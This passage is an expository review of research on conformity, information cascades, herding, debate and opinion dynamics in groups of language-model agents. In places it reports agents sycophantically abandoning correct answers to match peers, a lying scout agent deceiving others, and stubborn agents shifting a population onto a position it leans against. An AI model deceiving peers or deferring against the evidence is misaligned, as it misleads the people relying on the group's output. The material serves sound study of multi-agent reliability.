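At the rates Qu and colleagues measured, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right alone would gain about 15 correct answers if its peers were unanimous and always right, and lose 44 if they were unanimous and always wrong. If the peers' accuracy doesn't depend on which questions the model gets right, a unanimous group has to be right 74% of the time for the model to score as well as it does alone. Six copies of a source that is right 70% of the time would therefore make the model slightly worse. Six independent peers of the same reliability would help it a lot, because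 they would almost always be right when they agreed.

An agent can also harm the group by adopting the majority's answer, even when doing so is sensible for the agent itself. If it reports only that answer, the next reader sees another vote with no new evidence behind it. The agent could avoid this by reporting what it concluded before it saw the others' answers.

### Whether scripted peers measure social influence

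These experiments may measure how models react to odd prompts. Results for Llama 3.1 8B vary widely between studies. With unanimous wrong peers, it lost 79.6% of its right answers in Qu's experiment and 35.3% under BenchForm's Wrong Guidance. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), it followed a wrong majority in an Asch-style task between 0% and 1% of the time. The tasks differed in difficulty, wording and procedure. Qu's experiment showed the model its own first answer and then made it answer again, which may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B changed 44% of its answers even when all six peers said that they were unsure.

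*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* also tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It conformed to the wrong majority only when the prompt named Asch's experiment. Presumably, its training data described the experiment and the model reproduced the behaviour associated with it. Soffer tells the model that it is "participating in a study" and includes a text version of Asch's line-judgement task, so a similar effect could have influenced those results.

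The best reply, from Soffer and colleagues, is that a model reading an answer sees the same text whether it was scripted or written by a live agent. If a conversational tone makes a wrong majority more persuasive, as *Conformity in Large Language Models* found, then the same sensitivity to wording will also affect how live agents influence each other.

The reply works best for comparisons that change only one detail of the prompt. Soffer and colleagues changed only the group labels and the sentence about membership, and the results were nearly the same when they swapped the two colours. Qu and colleagues replaced committed peers with unsure ones, and the average rate of changed answers fell to 25.3%, lower than with any of their committed groups. A longer prompt full of names therefore can't account for the whole effect. These comparisons show that the content of peers' answers matters, but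 they don't measure how often an agent in real use will give up a correct answer.

The scripted majorities in conformity benchmarks are too unusual to show how well a model would do among independent peers. Six independent peers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand, so a model that learned to trust such a group would do well almost everywhere except on a conformity benchmark. Unanimous errors are much more common among similar models, as Kohli found with nine judges, so the benchmarks are a better guide to teams built from one model than to varied teams.

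Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what agents can do about a disagreement. If its peers all say that a function works, a coding agent can run it, and an agent with a search tool can look up a disputed date. Scripted peers that state only a letter can't explain their answer or change it when the agent objects.

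## Cascades, debate and deference in discussions between agents

When live agents replace scripted peers, each agent's answer enters the next agent's context and influences what that agent answers. An early mistake can therefore spread through a whole group, even if every agent weighs its evidence sensibly.

### The information cascade model

Two economics papers from 1992 explained how people can come to follow others' choices instead of their own information: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In the second paper's model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new technology. Each person has a private clue about whether it is worth adopting, and sees what earlier people chose but not their clues. An information cascade starts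 once the earlier choices outweigh any single clue. From then on, everyone makes the same choice and ignores their own clue.

Suppose agents take turns judging whether a program contains a bug, and there is a 50% chance that it does. Each agent runs its own check, which is right 70% of the time, and announces only its verdict. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent goes with its own check.

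Agent 1 has nothing else to go on, so its verdict matches its check. Agent 2's verdict also matches its own check, because Agent 1's verdict can at most produce a tie. Suppose both say "no bug", and Agent 3's check then finds one. Each check multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.7/0.3, so for Agent 3:

odds of no bug = (0.7/0.3)² / (0.7/0.3) = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3

That is a probability of 70%, so Agent 3 should say "no bug" despite its own check. It would have said this whatever the check found, so its verdict gives Agent 4 no new information. Agent 4 and every later agent are then in the same position as Agent 3.

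If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and Agents 3 and 4 start over. The cascade begins with the first pair that agrees. Both members of a pair are right 49% of the time (0.7²) and both are wrong 9% of the time (0.3²). The other 42% of pairs disagree.

chance of a wrong cascade = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

Adding agents doesn't lower this figure, because those who join after the cascade has started contribute no evidence. A thousand agents deciding in turn do about as well as five that run the same check independently and take a majority vote, which would be wrong 16.3% of the time. With 25 independent voters, the majority would be wrong only 1.7% of the time.

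Each agent still has good reason to follow the others. A late agent that does so is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if it relied on its own check.

A cascade also rests on much less evidence than it seems to. An agent that sees twelve identical verdicts and treats them as independent will put the odds that they are right at about 26,000 to 1. The true odds are 5.4 to 1, because only the first two verdicts carry information. One contrary public test result, as reliable as a single agent's check, can therefore stop the cascade. The next agent whose own check also contradicts the earlier verdicts will have equal evidence on both sides and go with its own check.

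People do form such cascades. When Anderson and Holt had students guess in turn which of two urns a marble had come from, cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds.

### Herding among agents that choose in turn

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for herding in 168,480 agents built on 13 models. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this with no information about each other's choices. Another 16 groups of 720 agents per model worked in sequence and saw how many earlier agents in their own group had recommended each song. In eight of those groups, the most recommended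 titles also came first in the list.

All 13 models recommended different songs when they could see the counts than when they could not. The winning songs also varied between groups with the same model, songs and instructions. For every model, when popular songs were listed first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents choosing alone did.

People in Music Lab herded too, but in 15 of 16 groups their later choices moved closer to what people preferred when choosing alone. For the language models, this correction averaged close to zero when popular titles came first.

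More capable models herded less. In the groups with popular titles first, a model's score on a general capability index had a correlation of −0.85 with how far its recommendations departed from its solo choices. Results for models without built-in reasoning varied more than twice as much between groups as people's results did. In the groups with popular titles first, results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less than people's. Today's stronger models may herd even less on a task this simple.

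The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked. Herding also weakened when agents could pick twelve titles instead of four. Part of the effect may therefore arise at the first step, where an agent sees only a title and the counts could well be better evidence. The task had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would disregard good evidence to follow a crowd.

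On a social network, an agent sees only what the accounts it follows have done. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of those accounts have shared it. The researchers measured how a single agent responded to different numbers of sharers, then used a standard theory of cascades to predict what a whole network would do. The predictions matched full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. Predictions that ignored the number of sharers failed. Developers could in principle use this method to check for cascades before deploying a large group of agents.

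### Multi-agent debate

An agent at the start of a sequence never sees the later answers, so it can't correct itself. Multi-agent debate lets every agent revise. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that most later studies use. Copies of one model answer separately, then read each other's reasoning and revise their answers for one or more rounds. The majority's final answer usually becomes the group's answer. An older safety proposal, also called debate, has agents argue before a judge instead.

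In one of Du's examples, two agents calculate the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed the number of rubies and got 225, while the other correctly got 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent corrected its ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

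Three agents debating for two rounds got 82% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69% for a majority vote without debate. On school mathematics problems the figures were 85% and 81%, a difference within the margin of error. Sometimes the group reached the right answer even though every agent started out wrong, which a vote on their first answers could not have done. But the debaters wrote more answers than the voters, so extra computation could explain part of the gain.

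Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, on general-knowledge questions in seven, and on school mathematics in four. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. Many of the other changes were one or two percentage points, which could be chance.

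An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Social pressure could explain this, but so could reasonable self-doubt, since an agent has most reason to doubt its answer when no other agent agrees. To find out whether the agents cared too much about agreement, Wynn and colleagues told them they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases increased them. The test can't rule out deference, because an agent that trusts its peers may follow them in order to be correct. Deutsch and Gerard's students also followed a wrong majority more when accuracy could win them a prize.

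Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy between agents in debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. They counted a debate as a failure if it didn't end with every agent giving the right answer. On common-sense questions, pairs of agents failed in 80% to 86% of these debates and groups of three in 43% to 52%. Adding a judge to choose between the two agents' answers reduced the failure rate for pairs to between 36% and 41%. The rates without a judge include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing, so they overstate how often an agent with the right answer gave in.

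GPT-5-mini also read the debates and scored how far each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself. Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for agents that had changed their answers to match others, so an agent that abandoned a right answer would tend to get a high score for that reason alone.

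Yao and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied how agreeable the agents were. They wrote eight instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst, and many of the best combinations mixed the two types. But the differences were small. Accuracy on common-sense questions ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations of two Qwen agents. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, so making the agents less agreeable was not enough to make a debating pair more accurate than one agent on these questions.

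### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

A simpler explanation is that debate doesn't give agents any new evidence. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several kinds of debate with a vote by five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best kind of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The Qwen gap comes entirely from a simple arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the same kind of debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks both averaged about 73%, so the safest conclusion for Qwen is that debate added nothing.

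Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of belief. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. When the agent reads the group's answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. An agent then reads all five answers, including its own. On average, 3.5 of the five are right, so

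expected new belief = (7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7

The belief will usually change in a particular debate. It rises to 12/15, or 80%, if all five answers are right, and falls to 9/15, or 60%, if only two are right. But these changes average out to zero in this round and every later one, so the belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

The theorem assumes that agents give a right answer no more weight than a wrong one, however good the reasoning behind it. It also assumes that the agents whose answers they read believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as they do. When this second assumption fails, an agent tends to improve if the others are stronger and get worse if they are weaker. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by showing that a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant on average.

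The theorem is about how often each agent is right. Debate can still make the final vote less accurate, even if no agent is sycophantic, because agents that have all read the same answers no longer make independent errors. In the example, a vote of the five agents is right 83.7% of the time before debate and 82.6% after one round. If the agents had started with weights of only 0.7 and 0.3, and so were easier to sway, the vote's accuracy would fall to 78.0%.

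To improve on this, debate needs a mechanism that favours correct answers. Choi and colleagues first tested an unrealistic version, which required an answer key, in which agents kept any correct answer they reached. Accuracy on formal logic rose from 50% to 68% after five rounds. In a second version, which needed no answer key, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. After two rounds, this raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 73.3% to 76.3%, just below the 76.9% achieved by voting without debate.

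### When debate helps

Voting also has a weakness, since it discards any right answer that only a minority gives. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can lock in wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, argue that debate is useful if it rescues enough of those minority answers:

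gain over voting = minority answers rescued + new right answers found − right majority answers lost

Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 12, at least one agent has the right answer but the vote is wrong, and on the remaining 18 no agent has the right answer. If debate corrects 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but makes 4 of the 70 wrong, the group's score rises by 3, to 73.

Zhao and colleagues compared four-agent debates with voting on two small models, giving both methods similar amounts of computation. Ordinary debate beat a vote over 20 answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 1.9 for OLMo3-7B. Without one set of 60 moral questions, debate's lead for Qwen3-4B shrinks to 0.8 points.

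Their other experiments are stronger evidence that debate can do more than a vote. They applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, at different points in the debate. This step raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the first answers. Accuracy was 78.3% to 78.5% when it was applied after two or three rounds of discussion, so the discussion added about two points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasoning or only count answers. They showed agents either a correct or an incorrect line of reasoning, matched in length and with the stated answer removed. For both models and on both benchmarks, agents were more inclined towards the right answer after seeing the correct reasoning. At least for these models, this contradicts Choi's assumption that right and wrong answers have equal influence.

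Bad reasoning can be persuasive too. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models by having scripted peers contradict them. On general-knowledge questions, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers when the peers simply stated a wrong one, and 24.9% when the peers added a short reason. They abandoned fewer, 18.6%, when the peers sounded certain.

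Other replies to Choi and colleagues change the theorem's assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the average belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confident peers are more often right. It also recommends starting with more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one agent has the right one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise the answers they read. The debate favours the truth on average if their criticism does. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises work by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat the initial vote under different assumptions. Their result is compatible with Choi's. In practice, whether debate helps depends on whether the particular group of agents can tell good arguments from bad ones.

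### Facts that only one agent has

The agents in these debates all start with the same question and the same information. In real projects, one agent may have read a file that the others haven't, and a vote on first opinions can then fail completely.

Four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows only one of them, and no two agents know the same one. Every agent sees three points for A and one for B, so even a secret vote would be unanimous for A. If they pooled their facts, they would choose B by four points to three. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

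Anthropic ran hidden-profile tests in which groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes, with scenarios that included hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

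The weaker models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong option, and discussion usually failed to correct the mistake. We can't tell from the scores whether agents left out the facts that only they had, or mentioned them and were ignored. Both happen in human groups, according to the research Anthropic cites. To separate the two, an experimenter could post every fact in the discussion at the start and see how much the groups improved.

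### Why one level of trust doesn't work

More trust between agents might help in a hidden-profile test, because the group would be readier to accept a fact that only one member knows. In Anthropic's lying-scout test, however, the agents trusted too much. More scepticism would protect them from the liar, but it would also make them dismiss the one colleague with the decisive fact.

Suppose an agent receives 200 claims that each come from only one source, and half of them are true. If it accepts 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, it accepts 80 false claims and rejects 20 true ones, which is 100 mistakes. If it becomes more sceptical and accepts only 30% of each, it accepts 30 false claims and rejects 70 true ones, which is still 100 mistakes. To make fewer, it has to accept true claims more often than false ones.

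Hussain and Nielbo measured a similar trade-off. Asking models to reflect on their answer added 7.9 percentage points to the share of right answers they kept when peers were wrong, but took 15.3 points off the share of wrong answers they corrected when peers were right. They then wrote an instruction to judge each answer on its merits, favouring neither the group nor the model's first answer. This added 4.9 points to the first share and took 10.7 points off the second.

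Only working through the problem before answering helped models both keep their right answers and correct their wrong ones, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often derive the answer. In those subjects, the share of right answers kept rose by 7.2 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither share changed reliably. A derivation helps because it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers.

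Agents that can't check a claim themselves may still have clues about whether to believe it. In the scout test, lies eventually contradicted honest scouts' reports, whereas a fact known to only one agent in a hidden-profile test is simply unconfirmed. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, which it could not have done just by being more trusting or more sceptical than the other models. Anthropic also points to human institutions that make such distinctions, such as courts, which give less weight to witnesses with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

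## How populations of agents converge and get stuck on an opinion

When agents in a population meet repeatedly, each can change its choice many times, whereas a debate ends after a few rounds and agents in a cascade choose only once. The whole population may still settle on one option and stay there. Researchers mostly study this with choices that have no right answer, so the agreement can't come from agents working out the truth.

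### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a group can come to agree on a word without anyone deciding on it. In the classic version, a program repeatedly pairs simple agents at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer. The speaker says a word from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer also has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. After enough meetings, every agent has the same single word, although each met only one partner at a time.

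Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a game in pairs. In each meeting, both agents picked a letter from the same set of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained the agent's last five meetings and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

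All the letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often, but some won much more than others. With the whole alphabet, A always won because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it from the start. In the ten-letter game, which left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no measurable preference in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

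A simpler game with only two letters, Q and M, shows where such a preference can come from. On their first choice, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. After one mismatch, they nearly always switched to their partner's letter. The asymmetry appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had played Q and then M next chose M 55% of the time. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, compared with the 45% expected if the letters made no difference. Over all histories, 56% of third choices were M. As M became more common, agents that used it succeeded more often, which gave them more reason to use it again.

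The agents were therefore unbiased only when their memory was empty. The model already treated Q and M differently, but only after certain histories, and the game produced those histories.

Once a group shares a letter, it keeps using it. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that already agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% is enough to change the group's letter. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings and played in larger groups. For a given model, the letter that groups favoured was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

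### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the players were copies of GPT-4o, Phi-4, a Qwen model or Llama 3.1, and they chose between two socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". The researchers first recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings. They then simulated agents by drawing from these probabilities instead of running the model. This let them study groups of up to a million agents, according to the university's announcement by Quadir.

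Interaction between agents could amplify a preference, so that a group settled on a word far more often than individual agents first picked it. It could also create a preference in agents whose first choices were evenly split, or reverse an existing one. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In the classic naming game, simple agents with a fixed bias only ever amplify it, so the other two effects seem to depend on how language models respond to their memories.

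The result also became more predictable as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of a hundred, and practically every group of a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". In a few cases the agents never reached agreement, including large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young".

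In a small group, a word that happens to win the first few meetings can spread to everyone before any other tendency takes effect, so the outcome depends on luck and on the agents' first preferences. In a large group, early luck in one part of the group cancels out luck in another, and most agents build up mixed histories with different partners. The outcome then depends on how the model responds to those histories, so a large group can settle on a word that its members would not have picked first.

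### Groups in which every agent sees every opinion

Agents in a naming game see one partner at a time, whereas agents on a shared forum may see everyone's opinions. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, then asked which opinion it wanted to support. The two opinions were meaningless labels, "k" and "z", and groups started evenly split. Agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

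In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Every model had a group size beyond which unanimity became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well within its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

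More capable models therefore followed the majority more closely, whereas in earlier findings Soffer's larger models conformed less and Hashemi's more capable models herded less when recommending songs. Those models could also judge for themselves, for example by answering a question or reading lyrics. An agent choosing between "k" and "z" has only the list, and a better model presumably reads a long list more reliably.

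### The majority's pull and the model's leaning

Most opinions aren't as empty as "k" and "z". De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "gun control" and "gun rights" or "coffee" and "tea". A single formula described nearly all the models' choices. Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B. An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity for A gives m = 1. The probability that an agent picks A is

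P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when its input is 0. The number β measures how strongly the majority pulls on an agent, and if it is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. The number h is the model's own leaning, and a positive h favours A. Because h is added to m, a leaning of 0.1 affects an agent as much as a 10-point lead for A among its peers. The "k" and "z" experiment needed only β, since it swapped the labels at random to cancel any leaning.

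The formula also explains the limits on group size. An agent with no leaning of its own still picks the other side from a unanimous majority with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has less than one dissenter on average only if β is greater than ½ ln N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. This is a strict standard, and a group that "fails to coordinate" can still be close to agreement. With β at 1.7, a group typically has about 96% of its members on one side.

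The two studies found different trends in β as groups grew. It fell for most models in the 2024 experiment, but in the 2026 experiment it stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, and the leaning weakened. The later experiment covered only three models and three opinion pairs. Newer models may handle long lists better, but nobody has tested the old and new models on the same task.

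### When a group can get stuck

A group stops drifting when the share of agents picking A equals the share that already hold it. In terms of m, this means

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists call this a self-consistency equation and use it for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up both with the other atoms and with an outside field. If β is 1 or less, the equation has only one solution, and the group always ends up on the side it leans towards. If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, there are three. One is a majority for the favoured side, one is a majority against it, and the third is an unstable tipping point between them. The group can stay stuck against its own leaning when

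|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The boundary comes from the point where the stuck solution and the tipping point merge. There the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the line it has to cross, so its slope, β(1 − m²), equals 1. This gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β), and putting that value back into the self-consistency equation gives h.

For β = 2, the square root is 0.71 and the second term is 0.44, so the boundary is 0.27. At β = 4 the boundary rises to 0.54, because agents that follow the majority more closely can stay stuck on an opinion despite a stronger leaning against it.

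The table shows how often an agent picks the favoured side when β = 2, depending on how many of its peers already hold it.

| Peers on the favoured side | Agent picks it if h = 0.1 | Agent picks it if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 15% | 8% | 17% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |

With h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks the favoured side 60% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will usually end up on that side. If only 20% of agents hold the favoured opinion, the next agent picks it just 12% of the time, so its share shrinks until it reaches 3.5%, where agents pick the opinion as often as their peers hold it. The other 96.5% of the group then hold the opinion that every member leans against. The tipping point between these two outcomes is a favoured share of about 40%. With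 h = 0.3, agents in every row pick the favoured side more often than their peers hold it, so its share keeps growing even if nobody held that opinion at the start.

A stuck group can eventually escape by chance. In a group of 50 with h = 0.1, the number of agents on the favoured side would have to rise from about 2 to 20 before the drift reversed. That is very unlikely in any one round, and far less likely in a bigger group, so physicists call such a state metastable.

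Chance matters more at the start. If 50 agents receive their first opinions at random, fewer than 20 of them will start on the favoured side about 6% of the time, and the group will then probably get stuck. With 500 agents, a start that lopsided almost never happens by chance. As in the naming game, luck can carry a small group past the tipping point, but a large group needs something else to push it there.

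### Which opinions are at risk

De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, the groups consistently settled on gender self-identification. When 90% started on biological sex classification, nearly every run ended there instead, and with smaller imbalances a run could end on either side. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the Gemma groups always moved to renewable energy, whatever the starting split. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification on the first pair, so whether the starting split can change the outcome depends on both the model and the question.

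The researchers then fitted β and h for all the models and opinion pairs and counted the pairs on which a group could get stuck. These made up more than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B followed the majority less and had fewer such pairs. The researchers tested the boundary on 20 random pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the side they leaned against. Groups below the boundary tended to stay on that side, while groups above it returned to the side they leaned toward.

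These percentages depend on the choice of questions, and whether a pair is at risk can depend on the wording of the prompt. Five versions of the prompt all gave an S-shaped curve, but β and h changed enough between versions to move some pairs across the boundary.

### Agents that never change their minds

De Marzo and colleagues tried to push groups past their tipping point by adding stubborn agents, which supported one opinion regardless of what the others said, and then removing them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50 ordinary agents, and the group kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The agents had no memory. The new opinion lasted because each agent saw from the list of opinions that a majority held it and picked it too, which preserved the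 majority for the next agent.

The model predicts that, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, moving a group off its favoured opinion takes about 28 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones, while moving a stuck group back to it takes only about 11. On average, the observed tipping points were close to the model's predictions. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% stubborn agents can be enough for the most vulnerable pairs, but in their example on gender, the stubborn agents made up 41% of all agents present.

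A stubborn agent could also gain influence by posting more often. Agents react to the opinions they see, so if they don't check names, they could treat ten posts from one agent as the opinions of ten peers. A fabricated list of opinions would also influence them, as scripted peers do in small-group conformity experiments.

The committed minorities in the naming game stayed in the group, so that experiment could not show whether the new convention would have survived without them. The removal test matters when investigating an incident, because the agents that caused a shift in opinion may be gone by the time anyone notices it.

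### Influence or a shared preference

Agents in a population can also agree because they all have the same preference. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to measure this effect separately from the influence of neighbours. Agents on a grid saw the yes-or-no states of their four neighbours and said which state they would like to have. Each group used one of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 mini or Mistral 7B. For all three, the preference for one answer was much stronger than the influence of a neighbour. De Nobili concludes that the groups mostly reached "consensus by shared preference".

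The comparison understates influence because it sets the model's preference against the influence of one neighbour, and each agent has four. For Llama at the lowest temperature, the preference was eight times as strong as one neighbour's influence but only twice as strong as that of all four together. Even so, based on the fitted values, an agent would still give the model's preferred answer about 94% of the time when all four neighbours opposed it, so agents would mostly agree even without influencing each other.

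The choice of labels probably explains part of the result. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had found that models prefer "yes" to "no" so strongly that swapping the labels at random could not remove the effect, so they used "k" and "z" instead. De Nobili also swapped the labels, but this only balances the preference across runs, and each run is still affected by it.

De Nobili's findings therefore fit the tanh model. A small model with a strong preference is far above the boundary, and groups of its agents agree because each agent already has that preference. Larger models with weaker preferences between the options follow each other instead. De Nobili argues that agreement is good evidence only when it comes from mutual influence, but in the cascade model, agents that merely follow each other add no evidence either.

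### From aligned agents to misaligned groups

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent individually doesn't guarantee that a population of them will be aligned. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Facing an even split, a model's agents favour one position, such as the one its developers want.
2. The same agents pick a position more often when more of their peers hold it.
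3. On some questions, this pull is strong enough to keep a group on the opposite position.
4. An unusual start or a temporary push can bring the group there.
5. A group that stays on the opposite position is misaligned.

The evidence for the mechanism is good within the experiment. The same curve fitted almost every model and question, and it predicted which groups would stay stuck and roughly how many stubborn agents it would take to change their opinion. The mechanism is much less certain to work the same way among agents doing real tasks.

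The agents had to choose one of two opinions, with no option to decline, qualify their answer or object that the question was badly put. If a reply matched neither opinion, the program ignored it and left the agent's opinion unchanged. An agent that refused to endorse either view would therefore count as still holding the opinion it already had, even if the experimenters had assigned it.

The agents also had no memory, and the prompt didn't tell them which opinion they currently held. An agent with notes on why it had taken a position could weigh those reasons against the list. That might make a group harder to push off its favoured opinion, but could also make a stuck group harder to free. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo acknowledged the lack of memory, stakes and right answers. He expects goals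 or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible if agents gain from agreeing, as in the naming game, but not if they gain from being right.

For models that can reason before answering, the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum. In Soffer's experiments, asking models to reason first cut conformity in half. A smaller reduction in β could keep a group from getting stuck. For example, with a leaning of 0.1, a group can get stuck at β = 2 but not at β = 1.3. The shares of opinion pairs at risk might therefore be lower for agents that reason before answering, as most now do.

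The weakest step is the definition of misalignment. A group counts as misaligned when it departs from the position it would reach from an even start. By this definition, a group that leans slightly towards coffee but gets stuck on tea is misaligned, and so is one that leans towards a harmful view but gets stuck on a harmless one. Flint and colleagues use the word in a similar sense, but explicitly say they don't mean a departure from human values.

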